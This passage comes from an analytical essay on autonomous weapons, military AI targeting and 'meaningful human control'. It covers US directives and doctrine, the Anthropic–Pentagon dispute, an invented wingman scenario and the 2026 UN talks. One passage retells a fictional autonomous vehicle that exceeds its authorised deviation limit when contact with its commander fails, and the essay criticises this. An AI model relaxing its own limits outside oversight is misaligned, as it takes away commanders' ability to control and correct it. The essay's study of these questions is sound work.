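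The defensive exemption covers supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if they select equipment rather than people as targets. Patriot's automatic mode and the Auto-Special setting on Aegis appear to fit. Such weapons are exempt because they must react quickly, but Patriot was in automatic mode when it shot down the US Navy F/A-18. Exempt weapons must still pass ordinary testing and a legal review.

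The 2023 text leaves out the earlier rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets after losing its data link. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, because a weapon designed to pick new targets would not meet it and would need senior review.

Much then depends on how narrowly an operator has to define a group of targets. The directive accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, they may attack some that were never in the formation, and it is unclear whether the brigade's commander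 counts as having selected those.

A weapon's category also depends on how armed forces use it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Similarly, an uncrewed wingman is semi-autonomous if a pilot approves each target, but it would probably need senior review if the pilot only sets conditions and the aircraft fires at whatever meets them. General White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" could mean the second arrangement.

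### Software that is not a weapon

The directive applies only to weapon systems, which excludes most of the software in a headquarters. If a missile system finds, identifies and ranks possible targets for its operator, the Pentagon has to test it under realistic conditions, train its operators and give it an understandable display. The directive does not cover a separate laptop program that does the same job, or the unguided shells an officer using that program might then order fired at the targets.

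In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that this misses where the decision to strike is increasingly made. They would count any software agent that can select and attack targets on its own as an autonomous weapon, whether it runs inside a drone or directs a thousand drones from a server. They point out that the present definition already depends on what a system does, so the Pentagon would only have to apply it consistently.

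Their definition would still not cover the Maven Smart System as officers are supposed to use it, because a person approves each target. If the Pentagon formally agreed with General Donahue that Maven is a weapons system, Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous. It would then be exempt from senior review but still subject to the requirements on testing, training and display. Those requirements are more useful than senior review for software like this, because its most likely failure is that a hurried officer accepts a wrong label.

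Bondar and Mande also want the United States to experiment with autonomy faster because, they argue, Russia is already learning from using it. They write that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but they later say that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that the V2U is autonomous.

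### AI in Operation Epic Fury

The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026 under the name Operation Epic Fury. Its forces used Maven, and Anthropic's AI tools ran on the Pentagon's classified networks for the same operations, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post article, says the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, the best-known figure for these tools' contribution.

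A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, so the time a person spent on each target cannot be worked out from that rate. Sixty reviewers working eight hours each could have spent nearly half an hour on every target, while ten would have had less than five minutes. Staffs also usually prepare the targets for the opening of an air campaign well in advance, so some of the checking may have happened before the war.

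"Identify" is also vague. A chatbot that found a new missile site in raw intelligence would have had far more influence than one that sorted a list analysts had already approved. The summary does not specify which of these the chatbot did, how many of its suggestions officers rejected or how many of the thousand targets US forces attacked. The figure is therefore evidence that US forces used AI for targeting on a large scale, but weak evidence about how well people supervised it.

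### The school in Minab

During the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Bloomberg cites an estimate that 120 children were killed but does not say who made it. The Pentagon announced an investigation weeks before it approved new targeting doctrine in April. Bloomberg's article, published in June, gave no findings.

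Bloomberg did not report that AI played any part in choosing the target. The military's use of AI elsewhere in the war is no evidence that it did so here, since with or without AI, a strike can hit a school because of an old map, a mistyped coordinate or a guidance fault. To establish that AI played a role, investigators would have to find out whether software proposed or ranked the target, what information it held about the building, and who checked that information. If software was involved, they would also have to show that it caused the mistake, because it could have passed on an error that people made years earlier.

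### The April doctrine

The new targeting doctrine is the Pentagon's official procedure for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg obtained a copy, which is unclassified but unpublished; the newest public version dates from 2018. A chapter on the future says that humans currently initiate actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

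On the ten-level scale, this would move a targeting system from level 5 to level 6 or 7, so a strike would go ahead if the officer did nothing. The change would therefore matter most when officers are tired, distracted or short of time.

Still, a chapter about the future does not authorise anyone to use such a system now. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI, says automation cannot replace human thinking, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It says AI-enhanced decisions need clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames, so work on it probably began long before the Iran war.

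Britain may be considering letting AI choose targets in war, but the evidence is very thin. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item, attributes this claim to the Financial Times in one line. It gives no details and does not show that the British government has changed its policy.

### A new directive within 90 days

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. The memorandum does not specify whether the update should increase or reduce human involvement, and it never mentions "human judgment". It requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective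 action when needed. A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition even if the person approved nothing in advance.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) worried that a rushed update might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Among other questions, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from killing American troops by mistake, and he requested answers by 26 June. The Office of Senator Gallego published some of the questions.

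The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No revised directive had become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The law requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days, but it does not require public disclosure. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the best guide to US policy.

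### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to put some of these rules into law. On 10 June it finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes in detail. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what a system must provide to satisfy it:

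- Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene and end an engagement.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must let a person take manual control.
- The system must give its controllers enough data to monitor it.
- It must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

The committee would also write the existing review process into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop it by reissuing a directive. The military would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that use.

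The record-keeping rule could do the most good. Outsiders cannot settle the argument over Israel's Lavender partly because nobody has published logs of how officers used it. But a record of the software's logic would not be enough, because investigators would also need to know how long the reviewer looked at each target, what the screen showed and how often the reviewer rejected one.

The draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also gives the main testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

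### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth told Congress in April that he would soon announce a subordinate command for autonomous warfare. By 30 September the plan had grown into an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which he announced in a speech at Quantico, Virginia. The command is to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces, The Straits Times reports in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019.

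Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Officials planned to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if no legislation comes. The title of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that he may have to.

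The announcement did not change who approves autonomous weapons or what judgment people must exercise over them, but the command would put pressure on the review process. Bondar and Mande expected its core to be a group that started with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for that group for fiscal 2027. The same few senior officials would have to review many more weapons, and the commander would have a strong interest in quick approval.

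### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed publicly over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI. Anthropic accepted military work, and its model Claude was already on classified networks, but the company objected to Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons, among other things. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

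This limit is stricter than US policy, because Directive 3000.09 allows a fully autonomous weapon once senior officials approve it. It would also rule out a future foreseen in the April doctrine, in which AI initiates a strike and a human only monitors it, unless the human's silence counts as making the final decision.

The June memorandum makes the government's case most clearly, although it names no company. It says that no company should be able to block, disable or secretly modify an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Unlike company executives, commanders answer to elected leaders, and a supplier that withdrew its model during a battle could get soldiers killed. Bondar and Mande make a similar argument for government ownership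 of the software that directs drones, comparing it to the nuclear arsenal.

Anthropic also has a good argument. A developer usually knows more than its customers about where its model fails, and manufacturers of ordinary equipment also state the conditions in which it is safe to use. An arms company that said its missile was unreliable in heavy rain would not be taking over a commander's authority. The comparison is weaker for Anthropic's other claim, that a human should make the final decision, because that claim is about how to fight as well as about reliability.

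The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If so, Anthropic's limit would have restricted it little in 2026, and the dispute was mostly about who decides what happens later. Whether the Pentagon had the power to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk is a separate legal question, which a court could settle without deciding whether Claude is fit to control a weapon.

### Whether approval amounts to control

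The Pentagon responds to all these concerns by saying that commanders decide every strike. An official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that AI gives commanders a more current and accurate picture. Discussing the network of AI agents he was introducing, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in June that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

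One advantage of this is that an identifiable officer has to order each attack, so a court or an inquiry knows where to start investigating. Another is that a person can refuse for reasons nobody thought to build into the software. But the statement describes present practice and contains no commitment about the future described in the April doctrine. It also doesn't define which decisions are "critical". Choosing which 50 of 500 possible targets an officer sees may not count as critical, though it largely determines what the officer can approve.

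Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on automation bias and the calculations of how little time reviewers have support this warning. An officer who approves a target without time to check it takes responsibility for the software's decision but adds little to it.

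Even with more time, officers could miss some errors. If a database still lists a building as a barracks three years after it became a clinic, an officer could study the record for an hour and still approve the strike. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help, for example by comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Such checks would flag possible errors, whereas most targeting tools are built to produce recommendations. They would help only if officers had time to investigate the mismatches.

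Owen Daniels, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that people can exercise human judgment only if they understand a system's limits, which requires work before the system is used, through development, rigorous testing and training (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). The Pentagon has an office to encourage this for all kinds of AI, including software outside Directive 3000.09. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 14 October that the office had filled three of its ten posts. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan, 29 were unfinished. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

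The auditors also asked officials about ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The principles are only guidance, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a rate for the whole department. But if nobody monitors a targeting tool after deployment, the officer approving its recommendations cannot tell whether it has become less accurate since testing.

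## What teaming adds to the debate on meaningful human control

The Pentagon's assurance that a person decides every strike resembles the British government's 2013 assurance to Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. The campaign group Article 36 asked what kind of control the government meant. In two papers that year, the group called for "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. Somebody would have to take a deliberate step to start the attack, and the people who planned and launched it would need enough information about the target and its surroundings and would have to answer for the result.

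Richard Moyes, one of the group's directors, later explained "meaningful" with two cases. He expected almost everyone to reject a machine that applied force with no human control. He also thought that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, has no real control. The officer who described approving Maven's detections with "Accept. Accept. Accept." comes close to the second case. The idea of meaningful human control has therefore long covered hurried approval as well as weapons that need no approval.

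The phrase "meaningful human control" spread among diplomats partly because they could support it without agreeing on what it required. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish list rival phrases that combine adjectives such as "substantive" and "sufficient" with nouns such as "supervision" and "agency". They also cite a complaint that "meaningful human control" is too ambiguous for making law and has no unifying theory.

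### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed that people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. The "system" includes the crew and their procedures as well as the machine. One test is to change a relevant fact and see whether the outcome changes. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had every reason to spare friendly aircraft, but the battery treated this one as it would have treated a missile. Although people fired the shot, the crew and computer together failed to track that reason.

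*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands it, and their own role in it, well enough for others to hold them responsible. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we hold them responsible because we trace the crash back to their decision to drink. The officer whose order led Patriot to shoot down a US Navy F/A-18 did not realise what the order would do, so investigators would have to look further back for someone who understood the danger, and they might find nobody.

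A weapon could meet both conditions with nobody watching it, and having an officer approve every attack would not guarantee that it met either. The weak point is the phrase "relevant human reasons", because those reasons can conflict. A commander may want to strike at once while a lawyer wants another hour of surveillance, and no system can fully respond to both. Somebody has to decide whose reasons take priority before an engineer can test whether the system tracks them.

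### The American objection

The United States has long resisted the term "meaningful human control" at the UN talks, arguing that people understand it in too many ways. In a 2018 paper for those talks, it added that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment, by reflexively approving whatever the weapon recommended. Automation can also help carry out a commander's intentions. A pilot has less control over the flight of a guided missile than over the aim of a gun, but the missile may be more likely to hit only the intended target. The US standard is therefore "appropriate levels of human judgment".

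Moyes had made the same point about reflexive approval, so the two sides agree about the worst case. They disagree about whether to set a minimum. A commander who sends a weapon to hunt radars over a desert for an hour has exercised judgment entirely in advance. The term "control" suggests somebody can still change the outcome during that hour. A government that prefers the term "judgment" keeps more freedom to use weapons that nobody can recall.

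### Control before the trigger

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar who studied military targeting, thought the debate concentrated too much on the final step of an attack. In a planned strike with a satellite-guided bomb, analysts may identify the building days ahead. Other staff estimate how many civilians the blast would endanger, a lawyer reviews the target, and planners choose the bomb and the direction of approach. The pilot may then release the bomb above solid cloud, aimed at coordinates someone else supplied. This pilot has little control over what the bomb hits, even though the bomb does not choose its target. Ekelhof concluded that armed forces already spread control across the whole targeting process.

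A NATO research group known as HFM-330 spent four years on the same problem. As Boardman and McNeish report, it described human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, either to produce a desired effect or to prevent an undesired one. An earlier NATO team had identified six things that give a person more or less control:

- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
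- the ability to change the system's behaviour, in advance or as it acts
- time to decide and intervene
- an accurate understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system and the quality of its information
- the ability to predict what the system will do

People who never meet the operator affect all six. If purchasing officials do not ask for a display that dates its images, every later operator will understand the situation less well. If testers try a weapon only in open desert, crews cannot predict how it will behave in a town. Boardman and McNeish therefore include buying, training data, testing, rules of engagement and staff training in the work of keeping control. They also want a way for people to report that they have lost control.

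The first thing teaming adds to the debate is the idea that function allocation is a decision about control. Engineers and planners make many of these decisions before anyone identifies a target, so a treaty that covered only the moment of firing would miss them.

### Control of a changing relationship

The division of work can also change after the mission starts. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) sets out five patterns of control.

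| Pattern | How people exercise control | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One operator directs or supervises the machine as it acts | An accurate picture of the situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | Several people share the job | A picture that is complete once they pool what they know | The crew of a Reaper drone |
| Prior | People give precise instructions in advance | The ability to foresee the conditions | The Harpy, which hunts radars for up to two hours |
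| Goal-based | People set a goal and the machine chooses the actions | Foresight, and an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | Fictional drones that hunt people by their faces |
| Teaming | People and machines coordinate when they need to | Justified trust, built up over time | Soldiers and robot dogs searching a house |

Each pattern suits different conditions, so Van Diggelen and colleagues do not rank them from worse to better. They do think responsibility becomes harder to assign further down the table. They judge the fictional face-hunting drones insufficiently controllable, because an operator could hardly predict how the drones would treat a lookalike or a target surrounded by bystanders. They call control through teaming "not yet feasible", because even the most sophisticated AI shows only elementary team behaviour.

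If this view is right, much of what armed forces call teaming is one of the simpler patterns. An F-22 pilot who tells an uncrewed wingman to patrol an area is using goal-based control, with some real-time control while the data link works. The pilot therefore needs to understand how the software pursues its goal, and cannot rely on it to detect a misunderstanding as a human wingman might.

Another difficulty with the two advance patterns is that control can depend partly on luck. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine a person who programs a drone to photograph a village while avoiding its sacred buildings. They say the person may have lost meaningful control if the drone meets a funeral procession that nobody foresaw. By that standard, an equally careless planner would have kept control on a day without a funeral. It would be fairer to judge the planning by what a careful person could have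 foreseen.

Second, teaming allows the pilot's degree of control to change during and between missions. Suppose a pilot approves every route that a new wingman proposes. After ten good flights the pilot approves only the destination, and after thirty only the general task. Then an update changes how the software ranks threats. The pilot has given up control gradually, without making one large decision, and may not know that the reasons for doing so no longer hold. Meaningful control therefore includes deciding when to give the software more freedom and when to withdraw it. For example, a squadron could return every wingman to narrow permissions after an update until its pilots had flown with the new version.

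Third, teaming draws attention to decision-support systems. Rules on autonomous weapons, including the US directive, usually leave these systems out. The theory of tracking applies unchanged to a program that ranks targets, since one can ask whether its list would have been different if a building had been a clinic instead of a barracks.

### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue for dropping the word "control" because it assumes close supervision, which an enemy can prevent by jamming the communications link and which slows an autonomous system down. They propose that a commander treat the machine more like a subordinate under "mission command", in which Western armies tell junior leaders what to achieve and why but let them choose the method. The commander would set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine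 would decide how to proceed within them.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route from the three it offers. The order puts concealment above speed and requires the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle and adds 2 to 3 per cent, a delay it can accept on its own authority. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's request to the commander fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when contact returns, and Hepworth and colleagues treat the episode as evidence of the vehicle's competence.

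That conclusion would be dangerous for an armed machine. The detour was sensible, and a good corporal might have taken it. But Hepworth and colleagues describe 5 per cent as the limit of what the vehicle could do on its own authority, and the vehicle relaxed that limit when nobody could object. If the limit had been "attack nothing within 500 metres of the hospital", most commanders would want it to hold when the radio failed. A commander using this approach would have to specify which limits the machine may relax and which it may not. The story also assumes that the vehicle interprets a spoken order correctly, which is the hardest part to build.

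The proposal also differs less from meaningful human control than its name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system with the ability to intervene, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already offered a broader account that permits delegation. Prior control also appears in the TNO paper, and Hussein Abbass co-wrote both that paper and the proposal. The proposal's treatment of accountability is more distinctive, since Hepworth and colleagues would place accountability largely at the level of the military unit.

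### Who answers for a team's mistakes

A machine cannot share blame as a human teammate can. Critics of the word "teammate" fear that an officer who thinks of software as a colleague will say "it decided" and feel less responsible for the result. Hepworth and colleagues, who favour teaming, give an example of how easily such thinking starts. A supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant might seem to have grown fond of him, although it does so because an oddity in its training has biased it towards a familiar signal.

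Defenders of the term reply that "teammate" describes how humans and machines work together, not the machine's moral status. That is a fair answer as long as the people who write orders and conduct inquiries maintain the distinction. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told KPBS for *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable for the lawful use of force, because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

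A harder objection is that control is spread across many people. If fifty people each contribute a little to an attack, each can truthfully say that someone else made the decisive mistake. Hepworth and colleagues answer that somebody always decided to deploy the system, so a chain of responsibility always exists. But identifying the people in that chain does not satisfy the tracing condition, because each may have lacked the knowledge that would make blame fair. Holding the unit accountable does not fully solve this either. An army can pay compensation, retrain a unit or disband it, but a criminal conviction usually requires proof of what a particular person knew and intended.

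Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, told the UN experts in March that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. If several people share that control, this requirement implies recording in advance who is responsible for what. A design team could sign for the known limits of its software, a planning officer for the area of attack, and a commander for the risk. Boardman and McNeish include such records among the measures they describe.

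The opposite danger is that everyone blames the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators even though a light on their panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

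The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand came close to becoming a moral crumple zone, whereas nobody was disciplined over the Vincennes. So even when a human approves a shot, an inquiry may assign blame unfairly or blame nobody.

NATO's six dimensions could help an inquiry avoid both outcomes. If an operator had ten seconds, a misleading display and no training on the fault, investigators should concentrate on whoever created those conditions. An operator who had five minutes and a clear warning cannot easily blame the system's design.

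### Enemark on armed wingmen

The ethicist Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, applies these concerns to uncrewed wingmen. He worries about software that selects and attacks targets, but has no serious objection to software that takes off, navigates and manoeuvres. In his view, control over targeting is meaningful only if a person has time to override the software before it does harm. That person might check whether the software has labelled the right object as a target, or check its estimate of the likely damage.

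Enemark sees an advantage in putting a drone's supervisor in a nearby fighter. Satellite signals to a distant drone can take a few seconds longer, which may be too long if a civilian walks into the target area after a missile launch. A short link is also harder to jam. But the pilot also has to survive the fight, and may miss a civilian aircraft in a list of supposed threats. Enemark argues that overloaded pilots may rely on the software because they have no alternative. He calls such trust "forced and therefore false", since the pilot has not judged the software reliable and so cannot properly take responsibility for its choices.

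Some military researchers have suggested helping pilots react faster with a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals directly between the brain and a machine. Enemark accepts that this might save civilians by allowing a faster override, but he rejects it for two reasons. First, a captured pilot with an implant might still be able to direct a drone, so the enemy might see the prisoner as a continuing threat and kill them. Second, a pilot who receives the software's output directly in the brain could stop experiencing it as something separate, and then overriding it would no longer make sense.

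The argument about prisoners is more speculative and does not apply to devices worn on the scalp. The argument about separation would matter even with ordinary screens, because a person can check a machine's conclusion only if they have an independent reason to doubt it.

Enemark also doubts that armed forces would accept deliberately slowed software, since they want to act faster than the enemy. He concludes that wingmen should remain controllable by unaided people. This would probably mean fewer wingmen for each pilot or tighter restrictions on what they may attack, though he does not spell this out. Another option is to move the supervisor to a less busy aircraft, as Australia did in its Ghost Bat test.

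### Three radars and a hospital

In this invented case, a fighter pilot is escorting bombers with one uncrewed wingman, which has one missile left. The pilot orders it to attack any air-defence radar that switches on within a marked area during the next half hour. Three radars switch on, and the software ranks them by how soon each will threaten the bombers.

| Radar | Surroundings | Time until it threatens the bombers |
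|---|---|---|
| A | Bare hilltop | 9 minutes |
| B | Farm track | 6 minutes |
| C | Car park beside a hospital | 4 minutes |

The wingman chooses C. To test for tracking, an engineer can run the same scene in a simulator without the hospital. If the wingman still chooses C for the same reason, it failed to respond to the hospital, which mattered to the pilot and the commander and under the law.

The engineers could program the software to give a lower rank to any radar near a protected building. The software would then account for hospitals on its map, but not for one that doctors had opened in a school the day before. A planner could get much the same result for the known hospital by excluding it from the marked area, without changing the software. Redrawing the area can satisfy the tracking condition because the condition applies to the people and the machine together.

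The wingman can sometimes attack C and still satisfy the tracking condition. A military radar is a lawful target, and the law forbids the attack only if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Additional Protocol I also requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Whether C offers a similar advantage to A and B depends on whether the bombers can fly around it. The pilot can consider that option, but the wingman cannot, because its order covers only radars.

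A better design would therefore have the wingman report C to the pilot and ask before attacking it. If the missile needs a minute to arrive, the pilot has up to three minutes to answer, which is enough time to reroute the bombers. If the link fails, the wingman could leave C alone and attack B. That would expose the bombers to C, so a commander should choose this default before take-off.

For tracing, suppose the wingman hits C and investigators ask what each person knew.

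- The pilot knew the order but believed that the software avoided hospitals.
- The planner knew about the hospital but thought that the pilot would approve each target.
- The software engineer knew that the ranking ignored buildings but expected crews to use it over open desert.
- The official who accepted the weapon had seen only test results from a desert range.

Each of the four people the investigators identified had some of the relevant knowledge, but none had enough, so tracing fails to link the outcome to anyone who understood enough to be responsible for it. Because the pilot gave the last order, he or she is the obvious moral crumple zone, the person likely to be blamed despite having had limited control.

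The air force could fix this by sending the engineer's warning to the planner, who would then have to remove the hospital from the area or sign for the risk of leaving it in. Tracing would succeed because one person would understand both the software's limit and the danger on the ground. But if the planner signed without good reason and changed nothing, the wingman would still choose C. Investigators could use tracing to hold the planner responsible, but protecting the patients would have required better tracking.

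### The 2026 United Nations talks

Diplomats have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties work by consensus. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though its chair officially dated the agreement to 4 September.

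The agreed elements affirm that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The wording was contentious. An earlier draft by the Group of Governmental Experts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The later version changed this to "control and human judgment", leaving "control" without an adjective. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked delegates to attach "human" to both words. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

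Human Rights Watch also urged delegates to keep draft measures that would let only humans change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and would ensure that people could deactivate or neutralise the weapon. A statement by Turkey, in another automatic United Nations transcript, suggests that some rule about mission parameters stayed in the text. Turkey said it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. It also denied that the text required constant direct control or created any new legal standard.

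Under Turkey's reading, the wingman could choose among the three radars because the pilot had authorised attacks on radars in that area. It could not enlarge the area or add a new kind of target. An armed machine that relaxed its own limits when the radio failed, as the fictional evacuation vehicle did, would probably break the rule.

In the last days of bargaining, negotiators removed much of the text that matters most for teaming. Human Rights Watch says that the United States and Russia, among others, insisted on changes, and that the final version dropped its references to design and development. It also dropped the requirements for predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC (2026) had valued these four requirements in the August draft because they supported a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The chair's later summary,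 in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, still mentions measures at various stages of a weapon's life and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's anticipated effects. The text therefore still covers more than the moment of firing, but it gives engineers much less specific guidance than the August draft did.

The convention's parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with these elements. The main positions were far apart:

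- **The ICRC** wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. These would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest.
- **Treaty supporters** wanted a mandate to negotiate. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour by September, 70 of them parties to the convention. Brazil, Austria and five others submitted a proposal, and around 100 countries backed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.
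- **The United States** proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, KPBS reports. In September it had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.
- **Russia** said in the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

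The conference ended in a compromise that gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop", according to Yeni Şafak. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

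The mandate now requires the group to produce a text rather than only continue the discussion, but the United States or Russia could still block a binding agreement in 2028. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, which is how the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions came about, without the United States or Russia. The ICRC pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might set a standard, but it would not bind the two countries that most opposed one in Geneva.

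### Whether the UN text covers decision support

Software that only recommends targets almost certainly falls outside the UN text, which describes weapon systems that can identify, select and engage targets. Maven identifies and ranks targets, but an officer selects one, and a separate gun or aircraft attacks it.

Whether a system falls within the description depends on what it can do. The chair told delegates that the purpose it was designed for does not matter. He also said that a system is covered if it chooses for itself among a category of targets, but not if it attacks a particular formation that the attackers picked out. "Radars in this area" is a category, so the wingman in the invented case would be covered. It would probably still be covered if the pilot approved every shot, as long as the aircraft could fire without approval. By the same reasoning, Patriot would be covered even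 in its semi-automatic mode. Under the US directive, by contrast, a weapon's category depends partly on how its operators use it.

This test makes it harder for a government to escape the rules by promising to keep a person in the loop. But a targeting system that physically cannot fire until an officer presses a key would fall outside the UN text, even if the officer had only 20 seconds for each target. That officer might have less influence over each attack than a commander who had spent an hour choosing where and when to send an autonomous weapon. The existing duties to verify targets and take precautions would still apply to the officer, and for now they are the main binding international rules on how armies use such software.
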